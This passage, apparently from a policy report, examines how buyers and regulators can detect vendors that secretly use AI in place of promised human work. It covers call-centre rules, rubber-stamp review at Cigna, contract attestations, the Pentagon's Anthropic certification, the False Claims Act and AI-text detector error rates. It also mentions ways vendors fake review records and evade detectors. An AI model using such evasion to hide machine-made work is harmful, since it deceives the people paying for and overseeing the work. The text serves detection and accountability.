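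In its comments to the agency, AnswerConnect predicted that most businesses would adopt customer service dominated by AI because the proposal gives them no reason to use people, CX Dive reports. The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, regards both AI and offshoring as threats to their jobs and wants customers to have a right to a human representative. Both organisations have something to gain from limits on AI, but the draft's wording supports their concern. Even the duty to offer a transfer applies to a call handled by a representative abroad, so a company that replaced its foreign staff with AI in the United States might no longer have to offer callers a person.

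Other parts of the draft would make AI less attractive. Companies would have to leave password resets, bank details and similar matters to a "customer representative located within the United States". If software isn't a representative, it couldn't handle these matters, even though companies already automate many of them. Broadband companies would also have to publish the percentage of calls handled by a representative in the United States. In the example above, that figure would stay at 40% after the switch to AI if the AI didn't count as a representative, and rise to 70% if it did. The FCC could easily settle this by defining "representative", but including AI would let companies report software as American customer service, while excluding it would exempt AI from the cap.

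A cap would also make secret substitution more profitable, because a telephone company would pay an American vendor several times the Philippine price. If that vendor secretly used voice AI, the telephone company would report the calls to the FCC as handled by American staff.

### Why the rules bind the buyer

If the vendor abroad in the insurer example pasted claim files into a chatbot, an American regulator could punish it only under a law that applies outside the country. American courts presume that a federal law applies only at home unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Crenshaw (2026), in *FCC Call Center Comments Filed*, uses this presumption to argue against the call-centre proposal on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He points out that Congress extended two parts of the federal law on telemarketing calls to people outside the United States who call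 someone inside it, while another part, on recorded messages, covers only a "person within the United States".

The regulator then needs evidence. It may be able to demand records or send inspectors at home, but its officials have no power to enter an office or seize a computer in another country unless that country agrees. They can write to the vendor, which can ignore them, or ask the local authorities for help. Those authorities may have little reason to hurry, since using a chatbot to summarise documents is probably legal there and the vendor employs local people.

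Even if the regulator proves its case, it still has to collect the fine. Courts in one country generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. A vendor is exposed if it has money or property in the United States or plans to do business there under its own name. A small firm that works through an intermediary may meet neither condition. It can also close and reopen under a new name, which costs much less than a large fine.

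Illegal robocalls show how hard it can be to enforce rules against companies abroad. In 2023 the FCC fined a group of companies, some of them in Panama and Hungary, nearly $300 million over billions of automated calls about car warranties. It found that the callers had used foreign shell companies and call centres to evade law enforcement and lawsuits. The agency is now considering fees on illegal foreign calls, which two industry groups, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2026), call "likely unenforceable against foreign actors". The groups' members would rather not have new duties, but the FCC's findings about the robocallers support their claim.

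The FCC can also act against foreign robocalls through the gateway companies that bring them into the American network. It can order a gateway company to block a caller, or order other companies to cut off a gateway that refuses. Outsourced documents don't pass through a gateway like this. The vendor's summaries arrive as ordinary files over the internet, and no regulator could pick them out from the rest of the traffic.

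A bond could solve the problem of collecting money, because the company posts a sum in advance and the authorities take it if the company breaks the rules. The FCC has asked whether telephone companies that carry foreign calls should post one, and a House bill would require up to $100,000 in some cases. According to CX Dive, consumer groups support the idea, while a trade association for answering services warns that $100,000 would hurt small American firms far more than large offshore call centres. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance also object that when a call has passed through several companies, it is impossible to tell which one is responsible. The same objection would apply to a chain of subcontractors. A buyer could also demand a bond from its vendor, but someone would still have to discover that the vendor had used AI.

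Given these obstacles, lawmakers usually put the duty on the buyer, because it has an address, assets and often a licence in the country. Under section 217 of the US Communications Act, for example, anything that someone working for a telephone company does or fails to do within the scope of that work also counts as the company's own act or failure. The FCC has held that this covers independent contractors even when they violate the company's policy, because otherwise a company could escape its duties by delegating them. The agency is seeking comment on how far this authority extends to foreign call centres.

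The FCC has used the same approach in privacy cases. In 2015 it settled with AT&T after call-centre staff in three foreign countries took and sold customer information needed to unlock stolen phones. It settled with AT&T again in 2024 after a contractor broke its contractual promises to protect customer data and AT&T failed to check. The FCC also penalised Verizon and Sprint after contractors used customers' information without consent. Both companies had required consent in their contracts, but the agency faulted them for not overseeing the contractors further. Two appeals courts upheld those penalties in 2025, although the level of oversight was not directly at issue. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review the Verizon case, so the appeals rulings don't settle the matter.

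If regulators treated AI the same way, a buyer would have to show that it had checked its supplier's compliance, not just that the contract forbade AI. Some labour laws go further and make the buyer liable for a supplier's violation even if the buyer checked. Governments can also restrict AI through the contracts they sign as buyers, which avoids some of these problems because the supplier has agreed to the terms.

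A regulator can bind only the buyers in its field. The CWA notes that the FCC has no authority over airlines, banks or Amazon, which all run large call centres or hire others to do so. The FCC's authority over telephone companies' call centres is also in dispute. It relies mainly on a law that requires a telephone company's practices "in connection with" its service to be just and reasonable, which Crenshaw argues covers only practices resembling the setting of rates. A federal appeals court read the law more broadly in 2025, when it upheld a rule on reporting data breaches, but the FCC later asked the court to pause that case while the agency reconsidered the rule. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a cap on foreign calls could well fail in court.

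### When a person signs what AI decided

Even if the law applies to the buyer, and the buyer can show that a qualified person approved every decision, that person may have barely reviewed them. At the American health insurer Cigna, for example, a system called PxDx compared the tests and treatments on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged those that did not match. Company doctors then signed the denials. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal records, that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off on fifty at a time took about ten seconds.

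Cigna replied that the system simply matched codes and was not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. Patients sued in California that July, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others go ahead. The plans in dispute assigned decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, but the patients argue that software made those decisions.

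At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have spent two minutes on at most one claim in a hundred, even if they spent no time on the others. They may therefore have studied a few claims and approved the rest in bulk. The time saved explains the temptation to review claims this quickly. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each but 10,000 hours at two minutes each, which would occupy about thirty doctors full time for the two months.

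Cigna's defences would be weaker under SB 1120, which California passed the year after the report. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would apply whether or not PxDx was AI. It also covers reviews done after treatment, and a doctor cannot consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds. But neither SB 1120 nor the translation rule sets a minimum time, so a doctor who spent forty seconds on each claim would be much harder to catch.

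A minimum review time would rule out the worst cases. Adults read ordinary English at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 1,200-word file takes about five minutes. A reviewer who approves 400 such files in an eight-hour day spends at most 72 seconds on each and cannot have read them. Proving that a reviewer did read a file is harder, because the reviewer can leave it open while doing something else, and a vendor can have its software wait five minutes before recording an approval to make the record look right.

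The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and official guidance says a human check counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that law to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and required Uber to give the drivers information about how it made the decisions.

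A reviewer's authority depends on working conditions as much as on job title. If a vendor pays reviewers by the piece, and correcting a summary takes ten minutes while approving it takes ten seconds, they will lose money whenever they disagree with the AI. Some may not have the original file, so they could correct the grammar but couldn't tell that the summary left out a heart condition. An insurer that wants real review would have to ask about pay and access to files, which contracts for finished summaries may not mention.

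How often reviewers change the result is the most informative of the three measures, but it can be misleading. If AI makes a serious error in 2% of 10,000 summaries and an honest reviewer catches four-fifths of them, the reviewer would correct about 160, and a reviewer who corrected none would be suspect. If a better model makes errors in only 0.1%, the honest reviewer would correct about eight. In a sample of 500 summaries from that model, the expected number of corrections is below one, so an honest reviewer and one who reads nothing could easily have the same record. A vendor can also inflate the rate by telling reviewers to make minor wording changes.

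The buyer can get around this by planting errors. It could add fifty summaries with known mistakes to the batch and count how many the reviewers correct. This works however good the AI is, and it doesn't rely on the vendor's records of time or edits. But the buyer needs access to the work before the review, and when the vendor produces both the draft and the review, the buyer normally sees only the finished summary. It would have to plant the mistakes in the claim files instead, for instance by adding a page from another patient's record, and see whether anyone objects. Even then, a chatbot might notice the stray page, and the vendor could present the objection as its reviewer's.

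## What is a vendor's signed promise not to use AI worth?

Most buyers rely on a signed attestation, the vendor's statement about how it did the work, rather than planting errors in the vendor's files. A vendor that is hiding its use of AI will usually sign too, so the signature is poor evidence that people did the work. The attestation becomes more useful once the buyer has learned of the AI use some other way, because the buyer can then show that the vendor broke a promise. Whether the buyer can also recover any money depends mainly on who signed.

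### What the buyer gets for the signature

An attestation is usually one of several linked terms in a contract. In the earlier example, the intermediary would promise the insurer that people read every claim file and wrote every summary. A flow-down clause would require the intermediary to get the same promise from the vendor abroad. Most of the other terms cover what happens if the promise is false.

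| Term | What it does for the buyer | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Representation (the promise itself) | Makes hidden AI use a breach even if the work is good | A dishonest vendor signs it too |
| Flow-down clause | Extends the promise to subcontractors | The buyer usually can't sue on a contract it didn't sign |
| Duty to notify | Brings honest mistakes to light | The vendor has to report itself |
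| Right to audit | Opens records and offices to inspection | Often reaches only the intermediary |
| Clawback | Returns fees without proof of loss | The vendor may have spent or moved the money |
| Indemnity | Makes the supplier cover the buyer's losses | Worth no more than the supplier's assets or insurance |

Morgan Lewis' *Cracking AI and Outsourcing Conundrums (Part 3)* reports that many companies forbid outsourcing providers from using generative AI without written consent, and that some also require notice when a provider's tools gain AI features. The law firm doubts that providers check their own software closely enough to give that notice. A word processor or help-desk program can gain a chatbot in a routine update, and the provider may then break its promise without anyone having decided to use AI.

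One reason to keep the promise narrow is that hardly any company can honestly sign "we do not use AI". A vendor could more realistically promise that a named employee read each file and wrote the summary without a chatbot, and the vendor's manager can check whether that is true. The narrower wording also makes it harder to excuse AI use by saying that somebody checked the draft.

A vendor's location abroad is less of an obstacle to a customer enforcing a contract than to a regulator collecting a fine. More than 170 countries, including India and the Philippines, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. If the contract sends disputes to arbitration and the customer wins, it can ask a court in the vendor's country to enforce the award. It would need lawyers in two countries, which may cost more than a small claim is worth.

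Damages are harder to collect from a vendor without assets. The vendor in the earlier example gains $38,000 a month, or $456,000 a year, by secretly switching to AI, on fees of $600,000. If the intermediary wins a claim for the full $600,000, but the owner has withdrawn the profits and left $50,000 in the company, the intermediary recovers at most $50,000. A $6 million penalty in the contract would not increase that amount.

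Holding back part of each payment for some months would be more dependable, since the customer would already have the money. But it is hardest on honest vendors. A 20% holdback on monthly fees of $50,000 is $10,000. That is the honest vendor's entire margin, while the vendor using AI would still have $38,000 a month left.

When the vendor is two tiers down, the insurer can benefit from having a claim only against the intermediary. A company that breaks a contractual promise is usually liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, so the insurer may be able to recover from an honest American firm what it could never collect from the vendor. Intermediaries know this and try to add the words "to the best of our knowledge". The qualified statement stays true as long as the intermediary doesn't know that the vendor used AI, which gives it a good reason not to ask.

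### Certifying that nobody used Claude

In 2026 American defence contractors had to find out whether they could certify that they did not use Anthropic's AI. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. Three days later a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A second memo moved the deadline to 29 September.

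The Pentagon relied on contractors to report their own use of Anthropic products. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors in July to find every Anthropic product in their systems, report what they found through an online form by 1 August, and remove it all by 1 September. Software companies often build on each other's products, so people using an application may not know that it sends their text to Claude.

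Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a note to clients dated 15 July, gives the fullest account of the forms contractors received. Deadlines and wording varied between agencies, and even between offices of the same agency. Some forms just had two boxes, for "does" and "does not" use Anthropic's products, and the law firm had seen one drafted so badly that a contractor could arguably tick either. Some prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, wrote their own versions, so a subcontractor might be signing something the government had never asked for. A company with several customers could get several incompatible forms in a week.

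In their questionnaires, the prime contractors also asked whether any subcontractor or lower-tier vendor used Anthropic's products to deliver the work, whether Anthropic's technology was built into anything the company supplied, and whether the company planned to adopt it. Some primes gave subcontractors only two options. They could certify that a comprehensive audit of their own systems and their vendors had found nothing, or admit to using Anthropic's products and attach a plan to remove them. A firm that had made a reasonable search and found nothing, but had not audited all its suppliers, could not truthfully choose either.

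Many of these questionnaires ended with a warning about the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. The crime requires a knowing and wilful falsehood, so an honest mistake shouldn't lead to prison. But a small subcontractor might not know that, and Mayer Brown advised its clients not to certify more than they had verified. If most signers follow that advice, the government will receive statements that cover only what each company happened to check.

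Contractors also disagreed, reasonably, about what counted as use. Government lawyers told a court that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system without violating the first designation. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warns that the same conduct might violate the second, because the usual contract clause under that law covers anything used "as part of the performance" of a contract. It was unclear whether the clause applied, because it takes effect only if the government issues a formal order against a supplier, as Mayer Brown (2026) had explained in March. The law firm Wiley reported no such order as of April in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Two contractors using Claude in the same way could therefore have signed opposite statements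 in good faith.

The courts then split over the ban. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she found the government had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

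The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating the restrictions built into Claude as a security risk. The majority also held that the law doesn't require bad intent by the supplier, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association critical of the ruling. The dissenting judge thought that Congress had meant the law for covert sabotage, not for a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will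 probably agree to do so, but it did not seem to have decided as of late November.

The Pentagon itself had trouble removing Claude. Hegseth first allowed six months, until late August. In early October, a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved Maven, its system for analysing intelligence data, to other models. The Pentagon controls its own computers and knew which product it was looking for, advantages that a contractor asking its suppliers' suppliers doesn't have.

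A vendor can sign with confidence if it stops using the product anywhere in its business. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested after the September ruling that contractors consider this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company can do this with one supplier's models, but hardly with every product that contains AI.

The episode was in most ways an easy case for certification. Contractors were looking for a single company's products, which can be traced through invoices, user accounts and network traffic. They also had little reason to lie, because a rival's model could do most of the same work at a similar price. Most false certifications were therefore probably mistakes, though there seem to be no public figures on how many there were. By contrast, a vendor that sells AI summaries as human work saves most of its wage bill by lying, and it can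 use any model from any company. If honest firms struggled to determine what they were certifying about Claude, a general "no AI" certificate from a vendor two tiers down is very weak evidence.

### How hard the signer has to look

Federal contractors have for years had to answer a similar question about Chinese telecoms equipment. Section 889 of a 2018 defence law restricts equipment from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese companies. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying systems that rely on this equipment, and since August 2020 from hiring companies that use such systems, even in parts of their business that do no government work.

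A company that wants a federal contract must state whether it uses the equipment, after making a "reasonable inquiry". The procurement rules define this as "an inquiry designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made the equipment, and they do not require an audit. In practice, the company can search its purchase records, ask its IT staff and sign. If it later finds a Huawei router, it has one business day to report it.

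The usual clause for supply chain risks, at issue in the Anthropic dispute, follows the same model. According to A&O Shearman, contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, report any use within three business days and, within ten, submit a plan for dealing with it. The clause doesn't require an audit either, so the prime contractors that wanted a comprehensive one were asking for more than it required.

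This is a sensible compromise for routers. A router has its maker's name on it, has an invoice, and stays in the same place for years. The inquiry can still fail, because some Chinese cameras are sold under other companies' brands, but an honest company that looks will find most of what it has.

Reasonable inquiry works less well for AI, and how well it works depends on who is signing. If the vendor's manager told the staff to use a chatbot, the company already has the information, and any honest inquiry would find it. If workers used chatbots on their own phones at home, the company may have no record of it, and the manager could inquire diligently and still sign a false statement in good faith. The intermediary has even less to search. It holds the vendor's attestation, invoices and delivery dates, and a reasonable inquiry would at least include asking why the vendor offered a price below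 what its staff must cost.

Even Section 889 is weaker for subcontractors. Contractors must extend to them the ban on supplying the equipment to the government, but not the ban on using it. A subcontractor can run its own office on Huawei routers as long as they aren't part of what it supplies. A rule against AI that followed this model would not cover the vendor in the insurer example, because the vendor uses the chatbot in its own office and supplies only text.

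### The General Services Administration's AI clause

On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the federal government, published a draft clause that would have required contractors to disclose every AI system used in performing a contract (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*). It would also have made the prime contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed those systems, even if that company was not a subcontractor.

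GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. The new clause applies only where a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data. It exempts models built into common products such as word processors, and models whose role is "incidental" to the main purpose of the contract. GSA made the change after strong criticism from industry. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, list the objections, including the earlier draft's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components, the sweeping licence it gave the government and the informal way GSA was making the rule.

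The March draft was too broad. A consultant might have had to list the AI in its search engine and its spam filter, and an agency that receives hundreds of such lists learns little from any of them. But a vendor that wants to hide its AI use could exploit the June exemptions.

Suppose an agency pays for people to summarise benefit claims, and a subcontractor pastes the files into a chatbot. The clause should apply because the files are government data. The subcontractor could argue that the agency was buying human summaries and that the AI was incidental to that purpose. This is a bad argument, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that the draft does not define "incidental". The subcontractor would have a much better argument if it used the assistant inside its word processor, since GSA gives word processors as an example of an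 exempt product.

The June draft is broader in one respect, because it would cover all contracts GSA administers, not only those on its main purchasing schedule. It also sorts AI suppliers into four roles, such as model developer and model host, and gives each role its own flow-down clause. A prime contractor has to decide which clause each supplier should get. Pullin and colleagues note that some of these suppliers may not know they are supporting a federal contract. The problem is worse with hidden AI, because the prime contractor doesn't know the supplier exists.

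Neither draft would require a person to do the work. The clause mostly covers data security, data ownership and political neutrality in AI output, so a vendor could replace its whole staff with AI and still comply if it disclosed its models and protected the data. Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### When the false promise costs the government money

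When work is federally funded, the False Claims Act adds much heavier penalties to the ordinary claims for breach of contract or fraud. A company that knowingly bills the government on false terms owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. The Act also covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to a subcontractor that had never billed the government but had sold falsely marked electron tubes to a prime contractor, which put them into radio kits for the government.

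A company acts "knowingly" under the Act if it lies deliberately, deliberately avoids learning the truth, or recklessly disregards it. In a 2023 case against the supermarket company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company actually believed. An intermediary that asked its vendor sensible questions and received convincing lies should therefore be safe, but one that suspected the truth and chose not to ask may be liable. This makes the Act one of the few rules that give an intermediary a reason to check on its vendor, and it weakens the incentive not to check that "to the best of our knowledge" creates in a private contract.

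The government must also show that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), in which a Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for therapy by staff, most of whom lacked the required licences or supervision. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it hides the breach of an important requirement, but it called the materiality test "demanding". Labelling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't by itself make it material, and if the government pays in full despite knowing about a breach, its payment is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter.

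*Escobar* helps a buyer that wants human work, since the dispute was about who had provided the therapy, and an appeals court later found that the clinic's misrepresentations were material. But agencies can also undermine their own rules under *Escobar*. If an agency discovers that a contractor used AI and pays anyway, the next contractor will cite that payment in its defence. A contractor could make a similar argument if the agency's own staff use chatbots for the same task.

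In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a criminal wire fraud case, the Supreme Court rejected a defence close to the one a vendor would most naturally raise, that the work was good and nobody lost anything. A painting contractor had won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by promising to buy its supplies from a disadvantaged business. It ran the paperwork through such a business but bought the paint elsewhere. The painting was satisfactory, and the contractor argued that the state had received what it paid for. The Court upheld the conviction because the contractor had obtained the money by lying about something material. A vendor that promises human summaries and delivers accurate AI ones is in much the same position, and wire fraud also covers private customers. American prosecutors would still have to get custody of anyone who lives abroad.

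These penalties are large, but a vendor that expects to escape detection might still take the risk. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example were a federal agency and all of the vendor's $600,000 in annual fees counted as the government's loss. Three times that loss is $1.8 million, and penalties on twelve monthly invoices could add about $340,000. The vendor gains $456,000 a year from the switch, so the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the vendor thinks its chance of having to pay is more than about one in five. That threshold could be higher, because a court might decide that accurate summaries had some value and reduce the loss, and a small vendor may not have $2 million.

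The Act's most useful feature for detecting hidden AI use is its reward for informants. Anyone who knows of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf, and the suit stays secret at first while the Justice Department investigates. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. A clerk who reported the vendor in this example could receive at least $300,000 from a $2 million recovery, nearly sixty times the average Philippine customer service salary cited by the FCC. But the clerk might not know that the customer was an American agency, and there may be no money to recover if the vendor is broke and the intermediary was itself deceived.

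Cybersecurity offers a good parallel, because defence contractors certify that they meet a long list of technical requirements. In 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was minus 142. The company corrected the figure about a year later, after the government sent it a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle, of which a whistleblower received $851,000. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million. Neither settlement required proof that hackers had stolen anything.

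Both cases suggest that attestations can have consequences, but they depended on conditions that are often missing when a vendor hides its AI use. The whistleblowers could point to written requirements and to internal assessments that contradicted what the companies had told the government. The companies were also American and could afford to pay. A vendor that tells its staff in a meeting to start using a chatbot may leave no document that contradicts its certificate. Requiring vendors to keep records of who wrote what would help a little, because a dishonest vendor would have to falsify those records too, and more of its employees would know about the deception.

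The promise makes the most difference once someone reveals that the vendor used AI. Suppose a former employee sends the insurer a message in which the vendor's manager told everyone to stop reading the files. If the contract only asked for "summaries", the intermediary can answer that it delivered accurate ones. Australia's employment department was in a similar position when it asked Deloitte for money back, and it had to rely largely on the errors in the report. If the intermediary had promised that a person would read each file, the message is strong proof of a breach, whatever the quality of the work, and a clawback clause sets the amount to be repaid. Under either contract, the insurer learns about the AI from the employee, and without the message it would have filed the attestation and paid the next invoice.

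## Can AI detectors show that a vendor used AI?

An insurer can run the vendor's summaries through an AI detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Detectors have flagged work by many people who had signed statements that they did not use generative AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that has required such a statement since 2023. In the 2025 round, the commercial detector GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, and a rival detector, Pangram, did so for 46%.

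The best detectors now make so few errors on ordinary prose that they can provide strong evidence against a vendor that delivers thousands of documents. A flag on a single document is much weaker evidence, and a lot of outsourced work contains hardly any prose to test.

### How detectors work

Many detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are neural networks trained on a large number of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Pangram's developer also looks for human texts that the detector mistakes for AI and trains it further on those to reduce false alarms.

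Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model estimates how likely each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity is higher when the words are less likely. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests AI. People also tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, and GPTZero uses that variation as well as perplexity, according to Epoch AI. But people write predictably too, especially in standard letters and probably in claim summaries. Neither kind of detector needs a watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as AI-generated.

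A buyer can now also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta was widely mocked for asking Claude this about a story it had published. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the latest models detect AI writing about as well as the detector Pangram 4.1. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One co-author works for Pangram's maker, which has little to gain from the finding that chatbots match its product.

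Cost is not much of an obstacle to using detectors. Pangram charges 5 cents per 100 words, so a client whose vendor bills $50,000 a month could check 500 summaries of 200 words each for about $50. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a fourteenth as much in the same tests.

### How often they are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold means the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts, so a low rate for one error means little unless the other rate is also known.

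Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, dealt with this by fixing the false positive rate. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write matching passages. They set a "policy cap", which is the highest false positive rate a buyer would tolerate. They then adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the cap and measured how much AI text it still caught.

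When detectors were allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human passages, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them, because it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. At a cap of 1%, it missed less than 3%. The same detector can therefore look useless or rather good depending on the cap a buyer chooses. A free detector based on a 2019 model missed more than 99% of AI passages at either cap.

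Those AI passages came from models that are now well out of date. In 2026, Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT, and on AI passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. When the models wrote from a plain request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, the three detectors missed at most two of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing in an imitated style, all three missed between 24% and 29%.

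Pangram's perfect score on 495 passages doesn't show that it meets a cap of 0.5% on false positives, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on that many passages. The 9,687 texts that Desai and colleagues used are better evidence, since the same reasoning puts the rate below about 0.03% for texts of that kind. Claim summaries are a different kind of text, and nobody seems to have published error rates for them.

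### One flag and many flags

Suppose the insurer's detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human summaries and catches 80% of AI ones. Both figures are worse than Pangram's in most of these tests. An honest vendor that delivers 10,000 summaries a month would have about 50 of them flagged. If one clerk slipped 50 AI summaries into the same batch, the detector would catch about 40 of them. More than half of the flagged summaries would still be human work, so an insurer that refused to pay for flagged summaries would mostly be punishing honest clerks.

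The number of flags is far more informative. In a random sample of 500 summaries, an honest vendor can expect 2.5 flags. If the detector's errors are independent, that vendor would get ten or more only about 3 times in 10,000. A vendor that used AI for 30% of its summaries would get about 122 flags, because the detector would catch 120 of the roughly 150 AI summaries in the sample and wrongly flag about two of the others.

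| Vendor | Expected flags in a sample of 500 | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.5 | 0.03% |
| AI for 3% of summaries | 14 | About 90% |
| AI for 30% | 122 | Practically certain |
| AI for 30%, but the detector catches only 20% of it | 32 | Practically certain |
| Honest, but the detector wrongly flags 4.5% | 22.5 | Over 99% |

A company that applied the ten-flag rule to 100 honest vendors every month would raise a false alarm about once every three years. The rule also works with a fairly bad detector. Vendors can evade detectors, but one that used AI for 30% of its work would have to get about 95% of that AI work past the detector to have an even chance of staying under ten flags.

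The buyer can also estimate what share of the vendor's work is AI-generated. If the detector flags a share *f* of the sample, the AI share is roughly (*f* − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate). With 122 of 500 items flagged, that is (0.244 − 0.005) ÷ (0.80 − 0.005), or 30%.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection rather than judging individual documents. It treats the collection as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P describes how often people use certain words, Q describes how often AI uses them, and α is the AI share. The researchers estimated P and Q from texts of known origin, mainly by counting adjectives such as "meticulous", and then found the α that best explained the collection. On collections where they knew the true share, the method's error was less than a third of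 that of the detectors used for comparison. Applied to reviews for a 2024 AI conference, it estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences. An insurer could use old summaries for P and chatbot summaries of the same files for Q to estimate how much of the vendor's work was AI, without accusing any particular clerk.

### When the errors are not independent

The last row of the table shows the main danger of this method. The vendor hasn't changed, but the detector wrongly flags its work more often than the buyer assumed, so the buyer will accuse the vendor almost every time under the ten-flag rule.

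Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the 4.5% rate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They set a free version of Pangram to a false positive rate of 1% on standard test texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was AI-written. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. At 28.5%, an honest vendor would get about 142 flags in a sample of 500, more than the vendor that secretly used AI for 30% of its summaries. The false flags also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to the sites' templates. Claim summaries usually follow a template too, so if the template's wording triggers the detector, hundreds of honest summaries could be flagged together.

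A better detector removes much of this problem. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, while the free version flagged 1,593.

Clustering by writer may be a smaller problem than clustering by template. The admissions essays allow a rough check because each applicant wrote five. Pangram's looser setting, which also counts essays it rates as partly AI, wrongly flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays. If those errors had been independent, about 13% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors clustered only slightly. But the applicants answered different questions in their own words, whereas a clerk who writes 25 nearly identical summaries might have ten of them flagged for the same turn of phrase. Ten flags on one clerk's work could also mean that only this clerk is using a chatbot at home.

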